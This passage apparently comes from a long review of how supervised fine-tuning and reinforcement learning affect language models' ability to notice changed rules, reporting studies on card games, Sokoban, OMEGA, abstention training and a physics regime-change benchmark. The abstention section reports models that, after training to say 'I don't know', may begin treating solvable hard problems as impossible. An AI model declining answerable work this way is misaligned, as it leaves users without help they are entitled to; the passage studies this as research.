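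The choice of training problems matters too. Training only on the car wash question would reward a model for always saying "drive". If the gift-card version is added, the model can be right every time only if its answer depends on the errand. So checking the final answer can reward noticing a decisive detail, as long as some training problems include that detail and others don't. Even then, the model might learn only to look for the words "gift card".

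### A changed rule in a card game

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of training tests something very close to a familiar-answer error. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a game in which you combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

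Suppose the cards are a king, a 6, a 5 and an ace, which counts as 1. The prompt gives the king's value, and the solution depends on it. If the king is worth 10, one solution is (10 − 6) × (5 + 1) = 24. If it is worth 13, that expression gives 42, but (13 + 6 + 5) × 1 = 24 works.

The second task was finding the way through city streets. The model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". These are the percentages correct under the new rules, counting whole games for the cards and single steps for the navigation:

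| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Most of the contrast comes from the damage that SFT did. In the card game, reinforcement learning produced a small gain, which depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The gain was about 6 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but only half a point with one round.

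Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first. Without it, the model's answers were so long and rambling that none earned a reward from the checker. But when Chu and colleagues started from a model that had had too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. This suggests that reinforcement learning may not repair a firmly established habit.

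### Varying the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the problem is the training data. The rule never changed in Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples, so the model could learn to answer them without using the rule.

They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which you push boxes onto targets. The fine-tuning examples called the moves up, down, left and right, and the tests gave them other names, such as 1 for up. In some runs, the researchers varied the names during training, using four random words for each example and stating what each one meant. These are the percentages of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

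| Training | Usual names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Old names, when told to use numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| SFT, written reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

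For the last column, the researchers told the model to use numbers but counted answers with the old names as correct. The model trained with ordinary SFT scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was not following the instruction. Varying the names during training almost completely fixed this.

Training on answers with varied names taught the model only to read what the moves were called, which fixed one family of errors. On a larger grid with two boxes, this model solved 9% of the puzzles, compared with 19% for the model trained on fixed names.

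In the card game, training on written reasoning helped more than training on varied card values. When every face card counted as 12, Qwen solved 7% of the games after ordinary SFT and 9% after SFT with varied values, but 85% after SFT on written reasoning with the old fixed values. It solved 82% after reinforcement learning.

This result is strong evidence that SFT doesn't have to make a model ignore a changed rule, but it doesn't clearly show that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. The written reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained on the same games by reinforcement learning. Their own reinforcement learning runs were sometimes weak, and Llama 3.1 8B solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles afterwards. They also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on the tests.

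### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Another imbalance is in the number of answers each method trains on. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve kinds of test outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, so the researchers also fine-tuned the model on as many attempts, about 138,000 in all. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning, and it did better when 10% of the solutions came from a larger model.

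Including the extra attempts helped even though most of them were wrong, perhaps because they contained some correct steps. Hou and colleagues also found that larger sets covered more of the rarer solution methods, and they argue that the rarer methods are what carries over to other subjects.

Some of the difference in "general reasoning" scores could come from how the models format their answers. On one broad multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the model trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and one of the fine-tuned models 1.1%. Guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so that fine-tuned model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form.

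The duration of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance on other subjects often fell early in SFT, then recovered and rose above its starting level. Researchers who stop training early could mistake the dip for the final result.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long worked solutions to Countdown, a number game much like the 24 game. The model's score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on a standard mathematics test, from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science. Countdown involves no science, so the model probably learned ways of working, such as going back after a mistake. Weaker models tended to copy only the length of the solutions.

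This is encouraging, because a general habit of checking would be a way of working. However, the model's score for following explicit instructions fell slightly, from 64.2% to 61.3%, and the scores of the two other models that learned from Countdown also fell. Ren and colleagues didn't test altered problems, but a model that follows instructions less reliably doesn't seem more likely to notice a changed detail.

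### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA*, a set of generated mathematics problems, separates three things that people mean by generalising. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from them in one of these ways:

- **Harder instances.** The model practises counting the rectangles inside a regular octagon, then has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
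- **Combined skills.** It practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. Then it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **A new method.** It practises counting words made from a limited stock of letters by listing cases, then gets a problem where listing cases is hopeless.

For the last of these, a practice problem might be to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases gives 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. The number of cases grows with n, but it is much easier to count all possible words and subtract those that use too many copies of a letter. With no limit on copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout use too many,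 so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Training helped most with harder versions of problems the model had practised, but the gains varied widely by problem type. On zebra logic puzzles, the model improved by 61 points at the difficulty it had practised and 53 points at the next level. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3% even after the model had practised all four easier levels.

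Training helped less when a problem combined two skills the model had practised. It raised the model's score on one kind of polygon problem from 13% by nearly 70 points, but scores on the combined problems mostly rose by about 6 points or less. The two pairs of skills that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one shrank those gains.

On problems that needed a new method, the trained model often scored 0%. Its score rose by 10 points in one group, but the researchers read the solutions and found that the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler variants. In the group about the rank of a matrix (how many of its rows are independent), training raised the score on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems designed to need a different approach.

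That drop is the closest result here to a familiar-answer error caused by reinforcement learning. It comes from one group of problems and one small model, so it may not be typical. But it makes sense, because the familiar method solved all the practice problems and training never rewarded the model for abandoning it.

The low scores elsewhere are harder to interpret, because a model can notice that the old method fails and still not find another. One test problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The practised approach is to try likely fractions, but none works. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4. Many people who saw at once that fractions wouldn't work would never think of that substitution. A much better test of noticing is an altered puzzle that is trivial once you see the change.

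### Training on many families of puzzles

Sun and colleagues trained models on one or two kinds of problem at a time. A model trained on hundreds of kinds can't rely on a single method, so it might learn something more general.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem and check the answers. The problems include sorting numbers, solving Sudokus and finding a route that visits every point of a network once. When the model gets 90% of a program's hardest current problems right, the program starts generating harder ones, so that the model always has something left to learn.

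They held out 50 of the programs and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, keeping everything else the same. The models trained on more kinds of problem consistently did better on the 50 unseen kinds. Because a single program can generate any number of problems, the narrowly trained models had enough data but too little variety.

The training also improved scores on ordinary tests. One model with 1.5 billion parameters had stopped improving much on its original training set. Training it on all 400 kinds of problem raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing power.

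Other comparisons support the same conclusion less directly. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that models that operate a computer did modestly better after learning from 3,000 recorded tasks across 80 software environments than from 3,000 across 10. The researchers used SFT, however, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B did better on mathematics after training on 20,000 synthetic coding problems of four kinds than on 25,000 real ones from programming contests. The two sets of problems differed in source as well as variety, so either could explain the result.

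Transfer also depends on what varies across the training problems. *Witness* (2026) describes training a model on puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Training on one set of boards carried over to new boards with the same rules, so the researchers concluded that they should vary the rules instead. That choice is reasonable, but success on new boards shows only that more boards are unnecessary. It doesn't show that more rules would help.

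Another option is to train directly on the combinations that the model failed on in *OMEGA*. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins two problem generators when one's output can serve as the other's input. Qwen3-14B averaged 61.1 after training on the resulting problems, compared with 58.8 without that training.

The results from Zeng and colleagues are the best evidence so far that training can improve a model on kinds of problems it has never practised. They don't show that the model learned to check for exceptions, because a new kind of problem isn't the same as a familiar one with a changed detail. A standard Sudoku, for example, is recognisable as one, and the usual method solves it. To test whether a model checks for exceptions, you could add minimal pairs to the 50 unseen kinds, such as a standard Sudoku and one with a single stated rule changed, and see whether selectivity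 also rises with the number of kinds in training.

### Rewarding a model for not answering

Training on problems with no answer comes closer to this. A model rewarded only for definite answers gains nothing by saying that a question is faulty. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%.

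They then had OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition problems to make them unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some number on a blackboard and erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, and the question is which number was erased. There must have been 69 numbers, which add up to 2,415. The remaining 68 add up to 2,408, so the erased number is 7. The edited version doesn't say that the numbers start from 1, so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

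The researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable maths problems written by people | 1 | 81 |
| Declines unanswerable factual questions | 1 | 94 |
| Solves school maths problems | 90 | 88 |
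| Solves AMC competition problems | 55 | 47 |

In mathematics, the model still solved 88% of the answerable school problems, which would have been impossible if it had declined four fifths of all problems indiscriminately. But it failed about a seventh of the competition problems it used to solve, so it may have started to treat some difficult problems as impossible. There were only 40 competition problems, and the results are averaged over eight runs. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, the model's average score on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

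The model scored 94% on factual questions after training only on mathematics, but all of those questions were unanswerable. The score could reflect either a general habit of checking that transferred from mathematics or over-correction. Distinguishing the two would require a control set of factual questions that have answers.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports a better result on hard problems. After similar training, two model families scored slightly higher on 450 answerable competition problems. But the measure counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, so it would not show whether a model now gives up on some attempts.

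When a problem lacks a needed fact, a flat refusal is often not the most useful response. The training in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also rewards asking for the fact or giving an answer conditional on it. This training improved responses to incomplete problems while keeping performance on complete ones competitive. The paper cautions that its tests mostly cover gaps in logical problems, not the vaguer questions people ask.

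All three studies train the model to notice missing information, but the car wash problem isn't missing any, and the usual advice is easy to give. Madiraju found that models object less readily when they can finish a calculation, so learning to spot missing facts might not help when a familiar answer comes easily.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

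Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that training often improved pass@k when k was small, but that the original model did better with many attempts. This can happen if training narrows what the model tries. For example, a model might solve each of two problems in 5% of attempts before training, then solve one in 90% of attempts and the other in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

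On this view, the training selects among solutions the model could already produce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes evidence that learning from a stronger model's solutions does widen the range of problems a model can solve, presumably because those solutions contain something new to the model.

Other researchers have found that pass@k improves after reinforcement learning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain a new ability by getting better at small steps it could already do, until it can combine them into solutions it never produced before. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The dispute is partly about whether to call that improvement a new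 ability or greater reliability at ten old ones.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly active by the end, and treats them as newly built. But a feature that is inactive on one set of problems might still be available on others, so these features may not be new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both papers could be right, since one examined reasoning features and the other arithmetic errors.

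Models would avoid many familiar-answer errors if they more reliably used abilities they already have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved the altered round-table problem in half of its attempts, and the models that failed on SaliTrap could usually name the obstacle when asked about it alone. But reinforcement learning can also make the familiar method more reliable at the expense of the alternative, which may be what happened with the matrix problems in *OMEGA*. Giving the model in that study a hundred attempts at each problem would help show whether it had lost the alternative method or just stopped trying it.

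## A physics study that tested both the failure and the repair

A model that failed *OMEGA*'s new-method problems might not have noticed that its usual method no longer worked, or it might have noticed but not known another method. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with physics problems, some of which stated the right formula. They then trained small models on the problems to see which failures each kind of training could fix.

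A regime is a range of conditions in which a formula holds. Outside that range, the formula still produces a number, which can look reasonable.

### Four versions of each problem

Adding carbon dioxide to the air changes the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off. Climate scientists call this change radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. When the concentration rises from C₀ to C, a common formula is

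forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

For a small rise, a straight line with the same starting slope does almost as well:

forcing ≈ 5.35 × (C − C₀) / C₀

If the concentration goes from 280 to 285 parts per million, the line gives 0.096 and the logarithm 0.095. If it doubles to 560, the logarithm gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71, but the line gives 5.35, which is 44% too high.

The effect grows more slowly than the straight line because carbon dioxide already absorbs almost all the radiation at some wavelengths (RealClimate, 2007, a blog by climate scientists). Extra gas matters mainly at the edges of those bands. The logarithmic formula is also a simplification. NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026), from the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, uses a multiplier that changes with the concentration of the gas. The uncertainty is about 10%, much smaller than the straight line's error.

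Ran and colleagues wrote four versions of this problem:

- an ordinary version with a small rise in carbon dioxide, where the straight line works
- an altered version with a doubling, where it doesn't
- the altered version plus a sentence stating the right formula
- the altered version plus a warning that the usual formula doesn't hold, with no hint of what to use instead

They did the same for 71 other cases from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. They call each case a mechanism, and they filled each one with 20 sets of numbers. Here are four more, with the answers for one altered problem each:

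| Task | Decisive detail | Usual formula | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much snow some heat will melt | The snow is below 0 °C and has to warm up first | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| How fast a tiny particle settles in air | It is about as small as the distance air molecules travel between collisions | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| What speed a weather radar displays | The target moves faster than the radar can measure | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |
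| How much water vapour the air can hold, as a pressure | The temperature changes a lot | 33.5 hPa | 42.5 hPa |

The ordinary and altered versions form a minimal pair. Both supply every quantity that the right formula needs, so a model can't identify the altered version by an extra number. The models answer by writing a short program, which the researchers run. An answer counts as right if it is within 5% of the correct value.

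The usual formula and its replacement had to agree to within 2% on the ordinary version. A model that always uses the logarithm will therefore get both carbon dioxide problems right. Using it for both is good physics, but the right answers don't show that the model has checked which formula applies. The car wash and gift card questions are different because always choosing the exceptional action there is wrong half the time.

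### How much accuracy the models lost

Ran and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 16 configurations. All 16 did worse on the altered version than on the ordinary one, by 13 to 57 percentage points:

| Model | Loss with reasoning off | Loss with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 45.8 | – |
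| Ministral 3 14B | 43.9 | – |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 53.1 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 | 12.8 |

(These figures leave out three mechanisms that the researchers later reworded. Including them makes every loss slightly larger.)

The larger models from other companies also lost accuracy with reasoning off. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 28 points. On nearly the same mechanisms, GPT-5.5 lost 12, GPT-5.4 lost 20 and MiniMax-M3 lost 32.

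Turning on reasoning narrowed the gap in four of the open models and widened it in three, most of all in Qwen3-8B. But the gap can widen even when a model makes fewer errors. On a separate set of 38 altered textbook problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 8.8% to 28.9%. The gap still grew, because accuracy on the original problems rose more, from 27.2% to 54.4%.

Many of the wrong answers are clearly familiar-answer errors. In the open models, 32% to 69% of wrong answers to the altered problems were within 2% of the usual formula's result, which is about 5.35 for the doubling of carbon dioxide. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share was 46%. The other wrong answers could have come from a different formula, an arithmetic mistake or almost any other cause.

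Accuracy on the altered problems also depended on the mechanism, which accounted for 44% of the variation. For seven mechanisms, every open model that could solve the ordinary version failed the altered one at least half the time. One of the seven is the forcing from methane, which grows with the square root of the methane concentration.

The researchers wrote all these templates themselves, so they also tested models on altered textbook problems. Changes that broke the original method lowered models' scores by 12.7 points more than changes that left it intact. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in competition mathematics. But the strongest models may have less trouble with such problems. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both versions, solving 78.3% of 46 altered textbook problems and 79.0% of the originals.

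The textbook problems come from a benchmark the same group described earlier in Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. One problem asks how a plume of pollution spreads on a totally overcast night. The air near the ground is usually stable at night because the ground cools, but clouds slow the cooling, so the right stability category is "neutral". DeepSeek V4 Pro chose "stable" because it was night.

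GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, made a different mistake. The problem specified which set of coefficients to use, but the model's program used another set, even though the model's description of its method listed the right one. Only 2 of 48 runs solved this problem. The researchers exclude this single example from their statistics, but it shows why they run the program instead of trusting the description.

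### Telling a model that the formula fails

Stating the right formula removed most of the loss. Accuracy then came within 14 points of its level on the ordinary version in all 16 configurations. The warning alone recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points.

A sentence that states the right formula also reveals that something has changed and which alternative to choose, so of the four steps that can fail, only the calculation is left. Models that need this sentence therefore didn't necessarily lack the formula. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that it might be in the model but not come out when needed.

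An experiment with a handbook helps separate the difficulty of finding the right formula from that of choosing it. On 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23% of the altered problems unaided. With a handbook of 60 formulas in its prompt, including the right one, it solved 54%. With only the right formula, it solved 97%. Having the formula available therefore added 31 points, and not having to choose it added another 43.

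The researchers also had DeepSeek V4 Flash label the usual formula valid or invalid while solving each problem. It labeled the formula invalid for 32% of the altered problems and 6% of the ordinary ones, so it could distinguish them to some extent. But it often used the formula even when it had labeled it invalid. Among its wrong answers to altered problems where it had labeled the formula invalid, 53% matched that formula, compared with 52% where it had labeled the formula valid.

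That comparison covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out any cases where the verdict led the model to the right formula. A more direct test was to ask the model for its verdict first, then remind it of that verdict before it solved the problem. This changed overall accuracy by less than one point, partly because the models seldom answered "invalid". Qwen3-8B did so for 1.6% of the altered problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 13.4% and Qwen3.5-9B for 18.1%.

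The reminder had no clear effect on accuracy, even on problems where the model had called the formula invalid. Accuracy on those problems rose by 2.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and fell by 6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, and both changes could be due to chance. The Qwen estimate is especially rough, with a 95% interval from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 15.

Asking the models to recall relevant formulas before solving a problem raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on altered problems by 11 points, but Qwen3-8B's by only 1. You would expect this if Qwen3.5-9B had already learned more of the formulas but needed prompting to recall them.

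### Reinforcement learning on the failures

Training on ordinary problems already helped a good deal. After reinforcement learning on 190 textbook problems in atmospheric science, Qwen3-8B scored 24 points higher on similar problems it hadn't seen and 19 points higher on problems from hydrology, soil science, ecology and environmental chemistry. Random rewards changed its scores by less than 4 points in either direction, so the improvement came from rewarding right answers.

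The researchers then trained models on 70 of the mechanisms. They split these into two groups, keeping related mechanisms together, then trained on one group and tested on the other, and vice versa. The training problems included ordinary and altered versions and never stated the replacement formula. In the basic setup, the model received a reward only for a right answer.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B's score on the 46 altered textbook problems, which were not in its training data, rose from 34.8% to 54.9%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has about 30 times as many parameters, scored about the same with reasoning off (56.5%). However, only Qwen3.5-9B had been fine-tuned on problems about related physics.

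Most of this gain may come from the models getting better at this kind of calculation, not at noticing exceptions. On the 38 textbook problems where the comparison is possible, the trained model beat the untrained one by 17.8 points on the altered versions and by 14.5 on the originals. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B, the gain was 20 points on problems where the method failed and 40 on unaltered ones.

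Results were similar on the mechanisms kept out of training. Qwen3-8B improved by only 2 to 9 points on the altered versions, depending on the training setup. With the basic reward, it improved about 19 points more on the ordinary versions than on the altered ones, so training widened the gap between the two. Qwen3.5-9B did better, gaining at least 15 points on the altered versions in three of five setups.

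### Why some formulas stayed out of reach

Before the training, the researchers measured how often each model solved the altered problems, to see which failures the training could fix. They drew 64 answers to each problem and calculated pass@64, the share of problems the model solved at least once. Each mechanism had 20 problems, so this took 1,280 answers per mechanism.

Qwen3-8B never solved 14 of the mechanisms in this test, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved 5. Reinforcement learning fixed only 3 of these 19 cases, where a case counts as fixed if the model afterwards solved at least half of the mechanism's altered problems.

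This follows from how the training works. As with GRPO, the model learns only from groups of answers that mix right and wrong, and here each group has eight. If each answer has a chance p of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is (1 − p)⁸ and the chance that all eight are right is p⁸. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

If a model is right 0.5% of the time, only about 4% of its groups are mixed. At 10%, about 57% are. This table compares those chances with the number of mechanisms that each model learned, among those it usually failed before training:

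| Right answers before training | Chance of a mixed group | Learned by Qwen3-8B | Learned by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | Under 4% | 6 of 32 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 4% to 15% | 10 of 14 | 2 of 3 |
| 2% to 10% | 15% to 57% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| 10% or more | Mostly over 57% | 10 of 10 | 16 of 16 |

Qwen3-8B follows the expected pattern closely. Qwen3.5-9B follows it less clearly, but its middle rows contain only seven mechanisms. The formula is also approximate, because p changes as the model learns and differs between problems about the same mechanism.

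The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for another 200 steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, with each problem appearing about ten times as often as before, but it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of its roughly 8,500 answers earned a reward.

The researchers also tried a stricter reward, which gave full credit only if the same program also solved the ordinary twin when rerun with the twin's value. This added about 3 points on the trained mechanisms, which could be chance.

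The carbon dioxide rule is one of the three exceptions. Qwen3.5-9B never answered the altered version correctly in 1,280 attempts, yet it learned the rule from answer rewards alone. Its true success rate before training could still have been about 0.2%, and practice on related problems during training may also have raised that rate. So a pass@64 of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the formula. A success doesn't prove that the model has it either, because only about half of the rare correct programs still gave the right answer when the researchers reran them with new numbers.

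These results support the disputed view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's occasional successes more reliable. But they come from only two small models, and the larger one learned 2 of the 5 mechanisms it had never solved, while the smaller one learned only 1 of 14.

### Adding worked examples

If the difficulty is that the model never happens to produce the right formula, a few examples might be enough for it to start doing so. Ran and colleagues tested this on 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved and that reinforcement learning alone had failed to fix in two separate runs.

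To make each training example, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the correct formula and had it write a program. They checked that the program worked, then paired it with a version of the problem that left out the formula. Fine-tuning on these pairs gives the model examples of correct answers to problems that don't state the formula. The researchers also included the ordinary version of each problem.

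The researchers randomly assigned each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 examples, with a separate assignment for each of two runs. After fine-tuning, every run went through the same reinforcement learning. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from some mechanisms being easier.

The model learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of 8 without them. Accuracy on the altered problems was 61 points higher with examples (95% interval, 39 to 83).

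Fine-tuning on a single example did little by itself. Accuracy was 3.3% afterward, but rose to 55.0% with reinforcement learning. With four examples, accuracy was 50.6% after fine-tuning and 87.5% after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the mixed-group formula, because reinforcement learning can strengthen correct solutions once the model occasionally produces them. Chauhan and colleagues' model, which kept counting from zero because it almost never produced a correct solution, might also have benefited from fine-tuning on a few examples before reinforcement learning.

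A second experiment, on Ministral 3 8B, gave a similar estimate of 50 points but did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Only three mechanisms had no examples in that experiment, and the model learned one of them anyway. The interval runs from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 94, so the replication is largely inconclusive.

Fine-tuning on a sentence that stated the formula, instead of a program that used it, raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, which could be chance. When the researchers asked for the sentence afterwards, the models never reproduced it word for word, and its content rarely appeared in their solutions. The models may not have learned the formula, so this result doesn't clearly show that they knew it and failed to use it.

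### A teacher that can see the formula

The researchers also used Qwen3-8B as its own teacher. The student saw the problem without the formula and wrote a program. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, saw the same problem with the formula and read the student's program token by token. At each position, training pushed the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's by reducing

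d = Σ P_teacher(token) × log [P_teacher(token) / P_student(token)]

where the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. If the teacher thinks a logarithm should come next and the student gives it almost no chance, d is large. If they agree, it is zero. Unlike a reward for the final answer, this can guide the student even when all eight of its programs are wrong.

The student's accuracy rose from 0% to 71% on seven mechanisms that it could usually solve with the formula in the prompt but had never solved without it. It learned the same five of the seven in both runs. Accuracy stayed at 0% when the teacher had no formula or had the formula for a different mechanism, so extra guidance wasn't enough without the right formula. Each of these two comparisons was run only once, however, and with only seven mechanisms, the interval around the 71% runs from 40% to 95%.

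The two methods worked on different mechanisms. The student's pass@64 predicted well what reinforcement learning would fix (AUROC 0.89), while the teacher's accuracy with the formula predicted it no better than guessing (0.51). For the teacher method, the teacher's accuracy was the better predictor (0.86, compared with 0.62 for pass@64). A developer could use these measurements to choose a method before training.

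Qwen3-8B failed to learn the carbon dioxide rule from answer rewards alone, but learned it both from worked examples and from the teacher. It did not learn the square-root rule for methane in any of these runs.

### Does the formula carry over?

The test problems used the same templates as the training problems, with new numbers. So in most of these comparisons, a model showed that it could solve the trained problem with different values, which is only slightly more than learning the single case.

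On the 46 altered textbook problems, Qwen3-8B solved 19.0% after training with worked examples and 15.2% after the same training without them. The difference could be due to chance, and the problems weren't chosen to require the formulas in the examples, so the test is weak evidence for or against transfer. The models that had learned from the teacher solved fewer than 10%.

The researchers could trace one mechanism from a template to a matching textbook problem. Liquid water in a cloud makes the air heavier, so you have to subtract its weight when you calculate how strongly the air rises. Every model trained on this template solved all of its altered problems, but 21 of 22 trained models failed the textbook version, which was about a thunderstorm. This mechanism wasn't one of those with worked examples, and a single case proves little, but the result suggests that learning to solve a template's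 altered problems may not give a model the skill to solve other problems with the same mechanism.

All the trained models had 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two much stronger models had none of this training, but turning on reasoning raised their scores on the same 46 textbook problems from 56.5% to 97.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.3% to 98.6% for GPT-5.5. Evidently they already had what they needed to solve these problems and used it more reliably with reasoning on.

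Those scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. When Ran and colleagues built the altered problems for their earlier benchmark, they kept only those that a leading model could solve with careful reasoning. If they selected these 46 in the same way, the selection partly explains why leading models score high. Both models also did better on the altered problems than on the originals, where they scored 91.3% and 92.8%. There are no scores for either model on the 72 mechanisms with reasoning on, so it is unclear whether they would do as well there.

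### Better answers without better judgement

A model can get more answers right without getting better at telling when a formula applies. To measure that judgement separately, Ran and colleagues asked whether the usual formula was valid and calculated

H − F

Here H is the share of altered problems where the model labels the formula invalid, and F is the same share for ordinary problems. This measure is selectivity again, applied to the model's verdict instead of its answer. It was about 26 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

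After training with answer rewards, the models gave better answers on the mechanisms they had trained on, but their judgement on those mechanisms got worse. H − F, the measure of judgement, fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B. H − F showed no clear change after training on worked examples or with the teacher.

A model can earn a reward for its final answer without giving a verdict on whether the standard treatment is valid. If it switches to the logarithm for every carbon dioxide problem, it will be right about both small and large rises without distinguishing between them. The fall in H − F may even overstate the harm. If the logarithm has become the model's standard treatment, it could reasonably answer that the standard treatment is valid for a doubling, and the score would count that answer as a mistake.

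In 166 cases where a model learned a mechanism, its accuracy on the ordinary version of the problem never fell by more than 10 points. But testing on the ordinary version can't detect a model that always uses the more general formula, because that formula also gives the correct answer there.

In many cases the models hadn't mastered the ordinary version before training. Among the mechanisms that Qwen3-8B learned from answer rewards, it had previously solved only 37% of the ordinary problems and 8% of the altered ones. Training seems to have taught it both how to solve these ordinary problems and how to handle the exceptions.

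Among the errors that remained on mechanisms outside the training, the share that matched the usual formula rose from 31% to about 51% after training with answer rewards, but did not rise after training with random rewards. Training may have strengthened the model's tendency to use the usual formulas. It may also have removed careless mistakes, which would make usual-formula errors a larger share of a smaller total. The wrong answers were also closer to the correct values than before.

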